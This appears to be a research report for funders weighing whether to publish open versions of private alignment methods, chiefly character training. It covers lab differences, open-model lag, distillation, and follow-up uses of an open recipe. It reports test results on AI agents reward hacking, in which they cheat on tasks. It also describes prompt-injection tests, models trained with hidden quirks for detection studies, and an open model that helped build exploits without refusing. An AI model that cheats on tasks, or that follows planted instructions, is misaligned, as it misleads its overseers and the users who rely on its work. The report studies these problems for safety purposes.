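| Outside tests of the product | Whether the model behaves as the method is meant to make it behave | Hidden instructions to the model can produce similar behavior without the training |

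A lab's published papers can be well out of date, as Claude's constitution shows. Anthropic's 2022 paper described only a list of short principles, but by late 2025 the company was also training Claude on the long document that Weiss extracted. Someone relying on the 2022 paper at that point would have known that Anthropic had a method but misidentified it.

Lambert warns that a specification is only as useful as the lab's effort to make the model follow it. A company may work hard to follow a mediocre specification or barely follow an excellent one, and outsiders can't check which. Testing the product helps. Maiya and colleagues told models to break character and measured whether their traits persisted. Trained characters persisted more reliably than characters set only by instructions. A funder could run the same test on each lab's chatbot, but a lab may add hidden instructions to a trained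 character, which would make the result harder to interpret.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety evaluations on each other's public models and published the results, according to OpenAI. Exchanges like this let outsiders compare models on tests that the model's developer did not choose, but they measure behavior and don't reveal the training method.

Asking lab researchers directly is probably the easiest way to get good evidence. Von Hippel's interviews suggest how they might respond. At 10 of the 11 steel companies in the study, staff routinely shared know-how with other firms, sometimes with direct rivals, and trained other companies' workers for free. Engineers typically answered a question if the information was useful but not crucial, and refused if it seemed vital to their company's position. Aerospace engineers stopped talking before a competition for an important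 government contract and resumed afterward.

A researcher who explains character training freely probably thinks that rivals already have it. One who refuses may be protecting an advantage, which would raise p for that lab and lower it for the others. But the refusal could also reflect a general company rule, so the funder should ask the same person about a method that everyone is known to have. If the researcher won't discuss that one either, the first refusal is very weak evidence.

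Researchers know less about other labs than about their own. Buck and Anders report hearing that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about the training method behind its reasoning models. A funder should therefore give little weight to someone at one lab saying "everybody has this", and should ask someone at each of the other labs. A concrete question, such as whether the team would run the published code or only skim the paper, is harder to answer from a general impression. The funder could also ask each contact for a probability, write it down, and later check which contacts were well calibrated.

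### Whether the labs are equally good

Recent tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, give a reason to doubt that all frontier labs have equally good alignment methods. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public record of safety tests on many companies' models. One test covers reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task.

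iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The rate was 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost 80 times the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra.

A second test, CheatBench from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, also found large gaps. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’ on tasks* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% chance of cheating, compared with 75% for Gemini and 78% for Grok. The low rates at OpenAI and Anthropic don't simply follow from having stronger models, since earlier research described by NIST, the US standards agency, found that more capable models generally cheated more.

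But there are several explanations besides better methods:

- One model may not represent its lab. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation than Google's Gemini 4 models, so its cheating rate may be a poor guide to Google's latest methods.
- Labs may have similar methods but different priorities. Gray Swan also hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to process. Two other Google models did best on this test, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts.
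- Some of the gap may come from instructions. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes curb cheating.
- Low rates may not carry over to other tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, and every one of them cheated, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports.

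Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI labs, so some labs may have had more practice with its style of test. The company says it pays for the public tests itself and has a policy against conflicts of interest.

These results are good evidence that the labs' models behave differently, but weaker evidence that the labs use different methods. They are even weaker evidence about character training, because a lab can give a model a pleasant, stable personality and still fail to stop it from cheating on code. They justify estimating p separately for each lab, with modest differences between the estimates.

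### Putting a number on each lab

A funder can combine such evidence by starting with the same p for every lab and adjusting it for each one. Suppose the funder starts at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, for character training because the idea has been public since 2024 and Lambert says the leading models use it. For each lab, the funder then estimates how many times more likely the evidence would be if the lab had a recipe as good as the release than if it didn't, and multiplies the odds by that number.

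The figures below are illustrative guesses.

| Lab | Evidence specific to the lab | Multiplier | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has described its own character training, and its models cheat little | 12 | 0.98 |
| OpenAI | It maintains a detailed Model Spec and its models cheat little, but it had the GPT-4o failure in 2025 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Google DeepMind | Its models did very well on one safety test but cheated often on two others | 1 | 0.80 |
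| xAI | Grok cheated often on two separate tests | 0.5 | 0.67 |

For xAI, the multiplier of 0.5 turns odds of 4 to 1 into 2 to 1, or a p of 0.67. A funder who thought cheating rates were irrelevant to character training would leave p at 0.80. A candid conversation with someone at xAI could easily change p more than the test results do.

Using the average of the four estimates, 0.84, for every lab would hide how much the labs differ. The chances that each lab lacks the method are 0.02, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.33, which add up to 0.63, and xAI accounts for slightly more than half of that total. The downside of the release therefore depends heavily on what xAI would do with the method, and much less on what Anthropic would do.

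Even a lab without the method may not save much time from its release. Cottier thought that late publication of GPT-3's training code would have saved top developers a month at most, although they already had similar code. A lab that has the idea, the staff and the computing power might build a good version within a few months of deciding to. If it hasn't yet, it may not care enough about the method to use the released version either, which would lower its a.

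### What a technique adds at the frontier

A lab that lacks a technique and adopts it may still see little improvement in its models' general abilities. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied how much of the difference between models comes from technique and how much from computing power, or compute. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted this equation:

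ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute figure is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The period term covers improvements shared by the whole field. The developer term measures how much better a company does than small developers with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is specific to each model.

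Dividing a developer's term by β converts its advantage into compute. β is about 0.79 and Nvidia's term is about 1.41, so Nvidia's models score as if they had used roughly 61 times as much compute as they did (10^(1.41/0.79)). Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for the developer and period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

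At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance differences to compute. The best score in their data rose from 30.2% with Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6% with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. The score gain was 2.5 points on the equation's logarithmic scale. Extra compute added 2.9 points, shared progress 0.7 and company technique only 0.3, while factors specific to the two models subtracted 1.3.

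Technique matters much more for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell about 50-fold over the period. Shared progress and company technique contributed about equally to that reduction. A published technique that raises general ability would therefore probably help developers of small models more than it would help frontier labs.

The finding about frontier labs is less certain than the headline percentage suggests. OpenAI's developer term is 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69, so the data fit anything from no advantage over small developers to a very large one. The terms for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise. Compute figures for the leading closed models are outside estimates. The companies with the most compute may also have improved their techniques fastest, in which case the regression could attribute some of the gain from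 better techniques to compute. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models such as o1. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

The bigger limitation for alignment methods is that MMLU-Pro doesn't measure whether a model is honest, keeps a stable character or cheats on its tasks. Gray Swan found enormous differences in cheating among companies that all have a lot of compute, so compute evidently doesn't guarantee good behavior. The results of Mertens and colleagues give a funder some reason to lower c for frontier labs, if the worry is that a release would make their models more capable, but they provide almost no information about p or s.

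They also leave out commercial gain, which is another kind of spillover. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users were so attached to the old model's personality that the company restored it for paying customers within about 24 hours. A better character recipe could help a lab win or keep many subscribers without improving its MMLU-Pro score. To estimate c for character training, a funder should look at what keeps users subscribed as well as at exam scores.

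## How far open developers lag, in models and in methods

A funder also needs to know whether capable open developers, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, already have the method and, if not, how long they would take to get it without the release. Nobody has measured either directly. Several groups have measured model lag, which is how long open-weight models take to match the capability of closed models. A funder may use that figure instead, but it is only an indirect measure.

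### Measuring model lag

An analyst can measure model lag by counting the time between an open model's release and the release of the earliest closed model that scored as high. DeepSeek's R1, for example, came out in January 2025 and matched OpenAI's o1-preview, which had come out 130 days earlier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) makes this comparison for major open releases since May 2024, using an index that puts old and new models on one scale. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3.

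This kind of count gives the age of the closed models that today's best open models have matched. It leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet, so it can't show how long the current leaders will stay ahead.

The research group Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into its own index. Because the scores are uncertain, it counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. In October 2025, it estimated that open models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months by comparing the best open model on each day from January 1 to May 28 with past closed leaders. The change in method may explain some of the increase.

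The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates the ability of AI models with a statistical model from educational testing. It assumes that an AI model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), and CAISI estimates each θ from results on many tasks. CAISI has used this approach to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, CAISI, 2026).

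Two other measurements cover only cybersecurity. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks on company networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index.

The table also includes a 2026 comparison of closed and open models on 17 benchmarks. It records when each group first crossed a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, and it separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions are not publicly available.

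| Measurement | Date | Design | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | Average since January 2023; near ties count as catching up | 3 months (3.5 before rounding, 90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | Daily comparison, January to May 2026; near ties count | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must score higher |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields, including non-public tests | About 8 months |
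| 17-benchmark comparison | 2026 | First closed and open models to cross each threshold | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Closest earlier US model in overall ability | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, cyber | July 2026 | Short tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry, cyber | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against the earlier closed frontier | 6–7 months |
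| Raschka, general index | December 2026 | Best open model on December 3 | 93 days |

Small developers who rely on ordinary computers face a longer lag. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run on consumer graphics chips match frontier performance within a year.

### Why the results differ

The estimated lag for a single model can change by months depending on the tests used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released two months earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months. The lag was five months on UK AISI's short cyber tasks and eight months on CAISI's wider set.

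In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a public science test (90% against 91%), but scored well below it on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI does not publish (44% against 60%). A model can do well on a public test because the questions leaked into its training data or because its developer tuned it to that kind of problem, and neither helps much on a test the developer has never seen.

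Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a faulty setup at the host lowers the scores. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 Pro on cloud chips it controlled and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

The measured lag also depends on the skill being tested. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (the visible parts of websites and apps), and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the race as reset. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was well behind in cyber skills. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier,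 Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to judge all past models by one fixed set of benchmarks.

Most of these figures are too low because they usually count from a closed model's release, and the lab may have had the capability for months before that. If OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, as Buck and Anders note, R1 was about 14 months behind OpenAI's private work. Limited releases cause a similar problem. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Z.ai's open model was also strong at building complete cyberattacks on its own. An analyst who counts only models open to the general public would start counting later and get a shorter lag.

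Four to eight months is a reasonable range for how far open developers lag in general capability in late 2026. The lower figures suit tasks that resemble public benchmarks, and the higher ones suit unfamiliar work.

### What developers can copy by distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, helps explain why the lag has stayed short. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks open developers keep up largely by distilling the strongest closed models, and expects the lag to remain at six to nine months. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing needed for broad capability several-fold, which would narrow a gap of that size but not close it.

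Distillation doesn't require much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from conversations with Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models, but several leading Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

Student models copy some abilities much better than others. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 79.8% on AIME, a harder mathematics contest. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 72.6%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% on MATH but only 28.9% on AIME. Similarly, a small model distilled from a well-behaved chatbot might seem convincing in ordinary conversation but do much worse when a user puts it under pressure, though these mathematics results don't test that.

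A developer that distills a chatbot's manner also gets that chatbot's values, and has to repeat the work for its next model. To choose different values, it still needs the training method. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less relevant to capability as well, because post-training now depends more on models learning from their own trial and error.

### Model lag, method lag and the wait for a substitute

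Model lag is the time open developers take to match a frontier lab's benchmark scores. Method lag is the time between a frontier lab's use of a method and a usable public version of it. A developer could match a frontier lab's scores in four months and still lack its character-training method two years later. The wait in the formula for V differs from both lags because it is the time one particular actor needs to get an adequate substitute. It can end before a public version appears if the actor develops the method privately, or continue long after publication if the actor can't use what is public.

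GLM-5.2 shows how far capability and safety behavior can diverge. CAISI found that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than US models did. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

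Z.ai may already have the relevant methods despite these results. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, and no publicly known attack hijacked it while it worked as an agent. Z.ai can evidently train a model to refuse. It may have put less effort into other safeguards, or decided that stricter ones would annoy customers. If so, publishing a better method would change little, and the funder should lower a, the chance that Z.ai would use the release.

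Commey's model gives a reason to expect such differences. In one version, actors choose how hard to look for a substitute, and they find it sooner if they value it more or can search more easily. Open developers compete for attention through benchmark scores, so they have a strong incentive to copy techniques that raise those scores. They may have less incentive to copy character training, which may not raise scores at all.

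Once one open developer has a good method, others may get it quickly. Lambert describes Chinese labs as deliberately sharing ideas and building on one another's innovations. But Lambert also sees a general shortage of frontier-quality post-training recipes, especially for adapting models to specialized work. For small developers, this shortage may matter more than the lag in benchmark scores.

### Method lags for four techniques

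The developers' own papers and announcements give approximate method lags for four alignment techniques. One is deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. Another is RLHF, and InstructGPT was OpenAI's first widely used language model trained with it.

| Method | Frontier lab's use or announcement | Usable public version | Lag |
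|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for language models | OpenAI makes InstructGPT the default for its business customers, January 2022 | Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, code for the full procedure, April 2023 | 15 months |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic's paper, December 2022 | Hugging Face's code, data and models, February 2024 | 14 months |
| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI's paper, December 2024 | STAR-1, a public dataset with code and models, April 2025 | 4 months |
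| Character training | Anthropic's post on Claude's character, June 2024 | Open Character Training, November 2025 | 17 months |

Each lag depends on which dates the funder accepts. Counting from when some customers first tried InstructGPT, more than a year before it became the default, would push the RLHF lag above two years. But OpenAI had published code for RLHF on the much smaller GPT-2 in 2019. If that counts as a usable version, the public had the method before OpenAI's customers did.

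The lag for character training is 20 months if counted from the release of Claude 3 in March 2024. If the university group published its recipe for much larger models in December 2026, the lag for that version would be 33 months.

Deliberative alignment spread fastest, for at least two reasons. OpenAI published a detailed paper, and a month later DeepSeek released R1, which gave outsiders an open model that could reason at length. Outsiders could hardly have tested the method before good open reasoning models existed, so model lag can set a minimum for method lag. STAR-1 used R1 to write examples of reasoning about safety rules, and needed only 1,000 of them. But it leaves out the second stage of OpenAI's procedure, in which the model practices and another model grades its answers.

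Four cases are too few for a reliable average, and they probably make methods look easier to obtain than they are. Each lab had described its technique in public, which helped outsiders rebuild it. A method that a lab has never mentioned has no known start date, so it can't appear in the table. The lags may be too long for a capable open developer, which could have built a private version before anyone published one. They may also be too short for a small developer, because the first public version is often hard to use.

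### How the lag changes the estimate

A short wait raises p and reduces M. Suppose an open developer began looking for a character-training method when Claude 3 came out, with the same chance of success each month. The table shows what a release in December 2026, 33 months later, would add over the next 24 months.

| Average wait | Chance of still lacking the method (1 − p) | Months gained if it does (M) | Expected months gained, (1 − p) × M |
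|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.03% | 4.0 | Under 0.01 |
| 9 months | 2.6% | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| 17 months | 14% | 12.9 | 1.8 |
| 36 months | 40% | 17.5 | 7.0 |

A funder who used a four-month model lag as the average wait would conclude that the release made no difference to this developer. With a 36-month wait, the release would bring the developer's use forward by seven months on average.

The safety value and the spillover both grow in proportion to the expected months of use. Suppose the developer has a 60% chance of using the release if it lacks the method, and each month of use is worth $40,000 for safety and costs $30,000 in spillover. With an average wait of 17 months, the release produces about $44,000 of benefit and $33,000 of spillover, a net gain of $11,000. With 36 months, it produces $168,000 of benefit and $126,000 of spillover, a net gain of $42,000. If the two monthly values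 were swapped, the longer wait would increase the net loss, so a long lag doesn't by itself favor release.

The funder may also learn, perhaps from the developer's staff, that the developer still has no adequate method, in which case p is zero. A short average wait then becomes much less plausible, since a developer with a four-month average would almost never still be waiting after 33 months. As with a frontier lab, the delay may also be a sign that the developer wouldn't use the release.

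### What could lengthen the lag

Chinese developers have rented advanced Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for such chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these rented chips. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, from three to six months.

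The release schedule alone could have an effect of that size. Suppose Moonshot's models are still two months behind at launch and no other open developer releases a better model between launches. With six months between releases, the lag would rise from two months to eight and average five. With a year between releases, it would rise to 14 months and average eight.

Other developers would probably fill some of that gap. According to Raschka, Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3. The rule does not target American companies' computing. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips, although these are much less powerful than Nvidia's newest. A company can also keep its best models closed, as Alibaba has done with its larger Qwen 4 model. The public would then lose access to the weights even if Alibaba's own capabilities kept pace.

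Frontier labs are also making distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defenses in October 2026, and labs often hide the text of their models' reasoning. If the developer in the earlier example, who had three routes to a method, lost the distillation route, the average wait would rise from six months to 12. Over a 24-month horizon, a release would then give that developer an average of 10.4 extra months with the method, up from 5.9.

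Chip shortages may affect method lag less than model lag, because some alignment methods need little computing, as STAR-1's 1,000 examples suggest. But a developer that adds new methods only to its major models would be slower to use a release. A method published at a random time waits an average of three months for the next launch if the developer launches a model every six months, and six months if it launches one a year. For a developer whose average wait for a substitute is 17 months, the longer wait for a launch would reduce the months gained from 10.1 to 7.8. The chip rule could therefore make open developers wait longer for methods and benefit more slowly when a funder releases one.

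## What safety researchers and small developers gain

A funder that pays for an open version of a private method usually wants to help safety researchers and small developers. To estimate their gain, the funder needs a (the chance that they use the release), M (the months it saves them) and s (the safety value of a month's use). For character training, the best evidence is what people have done with the existing open version. Maiya and colleagues published its code, data and models in November 2025, so others have had about a year to try it.

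### How the open version works

Maiya and colleagues started from three small open-weight assistants with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba and Gemma 3 4B from Google. They trained a separate version of each model for each of 11 personas. Eight personas are mostly stylistic: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical and poetic. The other three concern values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts humanity first, the "loving" persona is gentle towards all living beings, and the "misaligned" persona hides harm in helpful-sounding advice.

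The procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the stronger model's answers more likely and the small model's own answers less likely. Unlike RLHF, DPO needs no second model to predict preferences.
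3. The small model writes about itself. It produces 10,000 reflections in response to ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The researchers train it on these 12,000 texts so that it picks up details the constitution left out. In one biography, a nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

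The training uses LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. This keeps the cost down and lets people share a persona as a small file.

### How well it worked

Developers have two cheaper alternatives to character training for giving a model a persona. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Activation steering pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. Maiya and colleagues compared all three methods in the earlier break-character test, using eight instructions to drop the persona. A small classifier trained to recognize the 11 personas checked the answers. Steering held up much better than system prompts on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Character training had the best average.

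In a second test, the original model wrote the first answer and the trained model continued the conversation. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for that test. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses a persona or reports the wrong one.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognized after a generic first answer, steps 1–2 only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
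| The same test after all three steps (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Judged more coherent than a system prompt | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| Judged more coherent than steering | 78% | 94% | 82% |
| General knowledge (MMLU), before and after "flourishing" training | 67.4%, 64.1% | 74.1%, 74.2% | 60.6%, 59.5% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA), before and after "flourishing" training | 45.9%, 42.9% | 54.7%, 47.9% | 43.9%, 44.5% |

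The third step clearly helped all three models stay in character. The advantage over a system prompt is less clear for Gemma, since 57% is close to an even split and has a standard error of about six points. GLM 4.5 Air judged coherence and had also written the model answers for training, so its scores may be biased toward its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest adding human raters.

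The paper reports that only the misaligned persona notably reduced general capability. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, fell by about seven points with both the flourishing and loving personas. The standard errors are about 1.2 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen also gained more than ten points on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. A researcher studying honesty would need to know why the scores changed before relying on these models.

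### Who has used it

Citations and downloads measure attention. To estimate *a*, a funder needs cases in which somebody trained a model with the method or studied a model trained with it. By December 2026 there were at least six such cases.

Three of them studied the personas that the original project designed. In *EigenBench* (2025), language models judge one another against a written set of values, and the results for a loving version of Llama supported the method. *Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous draft, applied the same test to all 11 Qwen personas. On average, each persona's score on its own constitution rose by 156 points. Since 400 points represent a tenfold difference, the underlying score rose about 2.5-fold.

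The third, *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, was much less favorable. It tested the released models as agents that sent emails. The classifier recognized their personas with an F1 of 0.86 to 0.94 in ordinary chat but only 0.29 to 0.55 in the emails. Guessing would score about 0.09, so some of the character still showed. A commenter pointed out that the models may write more formally in emails whether or not they are acting as agents. Either way, a company that wants an honest agent can't assume that training it on chats will be enough.

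The other three adapted the training procedure. *Persona cartography* used it to raise or lower five human personality traits in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Strengthening agreeableness and conscientiousness together made Llama comply less often with harmful requests, with little increase in refusals of harmless ones. The project also trained a control version using a constitution with instructions not to vary on any of the five traits. This control training still changed how often Llama wrongly apologized, by almost as much as the agreeableness training did.

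The remaining two were hobby projects. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters* reports 47 training runs on Llama 3.1 8B with a different order of steps. Under pressure, the trained models broke character 35% of the time, down from 65%, though their reasoning got slightly worse. *Does model size matter?* is a blog post that extends the work of Maiya and colleagues to a 70-billion-parameter model. It compares sycophantic versions of two Llama models. The small one agreed that the Earth was flat, while the large one praised the user's curiosity but stuck to the facts.

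Other work has used the idea but not the procedure. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote constitutions that describe an agent as cautious with money and other resources, then trained models on them with their own method. Researchers have also published lists of experiments that would improve the open pipeline, but these lists count only as attention until somebody runs the experiments.

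Four research uses in 13 months suggest that a is well above zero for researchers, but they are weaker evidence about M. The ingredients, including DPO and Constitutional AI, were already public, so a team that could modify the pipeline could probably have built a rough version within months. M is probably longer for people who needed the finished models.

The follow-up also raises p for the university group's proposal. Outsiders have already applied versions of the method to models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, so a recipe that only worked at those sizes would add little, while one that also worked for agents would fill a gap in the existing work.

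### What a public method allows

Researchers can already study Claude or ChatGPT through an API, a service that lets their programs send text to the model and receive its answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three problems with this. The company may change or retire the model, which would prevent a later team from repeating the experiment. Outsiders can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of hidden instructions and filters. They also see only the model's text, not its internal activity or the probabilities it gave to other possible answers.

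A researcher who wants to know which part of character training makes a model resist flattery can use the public method to leave out the third step, change one line of the constitution or train a control version. Through an API, the researcher can only compare finished products that differ in many ways.

Downloading an open-weight model wouldn't be enough for this, because researchers can't tell from its final weights what each stage of training did. Michaelov and colleagues say that answering such questions often requires the training data and intermediate versions of the model, so a grant that also paid for publishing these would raise s for researchers.

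Researchers who want to find out how Claude's manner affects its users, or to document a harm it causes, have to study the commercial product itself. They can already do this through the API, so the release would add almost nothing for them.

### Whether results hold for the private original

The main doubt about s is whether results on an open imitation apply to the model a lab sells. Safety researchers face a similar problem with "model organisms", which they train to misbehave or act oddly so they can try out ways of detecting it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tests how much the results depend on the training method.

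Researchers gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and tuned them so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. They then used four techniques to try to detect the quirks from the models' internal activity. Success varied greatly with the training method. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers had mixed them into the model's original post-training, which is closer to what a company would do. They were generally much harder to detect in models that had learned them from another model's answers.

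Maiya and colleagues added their personas to finished assistants, whereas a lab may build character into its main post-training. An auditing tool that works on the open version could therefore fail on the private one. But the open procedure also trains on another model's answers, so a tool could instead fail on the open version and work on the private one. Szablewski and colleagues tested models with only about one billion parameters, and their results concern reading the models' internal activity. Findings about what a model says or does might carry over better.

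Other results give more reasons for caution:

- Size matters. In the flat-Earth comparison, the larger model kept more of its original character. That was one persona in one blogger's experiment, but nearly all the published work uses models far smaller than a lab's.
- So does the model family. Dhoot and colleagues found that Gemma models absorbed a cautious character much more fully than Qwen models did, although both could follow it as a system prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Opening the black box of character training*, also describes Qwen's personality as harder to change.
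- Later training can undo some of the effect. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a different recipe and found that character training did not stop a model from learning to break its rules when later reinforcement learning rewarded it.

A funder can include the doubt in the estimate by splitting s into two parts:

s = s₁ + t × s₂

Here s₁ is the value of what researchers learn about open models from a month's work, s₂ is the value of what they would learn about private models if the results also applied there, and t is the chance that the results do apply. The value s₁ can be substantial because many people use open models.

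Suppose 40 research teams might use a recipe for larger models. The funder values a month of one team's use at $1,000 for open models and $2,000 for private ones, and sets t at 0.25. Then s is $1,000 + 0.25 × $2,000, or $1,500 a month per team and $60,000 a month for all 40. Suppose also that half the teams already have an adequate substitute and 30% of the rest would use the release. If their average wait would otherwise be 12 months, M is 10.4 months over a 24-month horizon. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.3 × 10.4 × $60,000, or about $94,000. It would be about $62,000 if t were zero and $187,000 if t were one.

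The cheapest way to improve the estimate of t may be to ask a lab to repeat one published finding on its own model. The lab could report whether the result held without revealing how it trained the model.

### Whether small developers would use it

None of the six uses above comes from a company that put the method into a product. This is only weak evidence that companies don't use it, since a small firm has little reason to announce how it trained its assistant. A funder would have to ask firms directly, and should give a wide range for commercial use until it has.

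Computing costs are unlikely to deter safety researchers and small developers, at least for small models. *Teaching AI to Embody Characters* estimates $8 to $10 per character, though the author reports spending only about $50 on all 47 runs. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes training a set of models on written principles, starting from a seven-billion-parameter model. Repeating all of it takes a few hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-center chip.

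Staff time probably matters more. Lambert found it easy to train a character into a model but hard to make sure the data expressed the intended character. A firm with two engineers would have to write the constitution, check the results with real customers and repeat the work whenever it changed its base model.

Many firms may not need the method, because small developers usually start from a model that its maker has already trained to be helpful and harmless. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, training Qwen on the flourishing constitution, which the draft calls "goodness", raised its goodness score by only 15 points, or about 9% on the underlying scale, probably because Qwen was already close to what the constitution described. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, even the loving one, lowered that score. A firm that used the method to make its assistant funnier could therefore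 make it slightly less safe.

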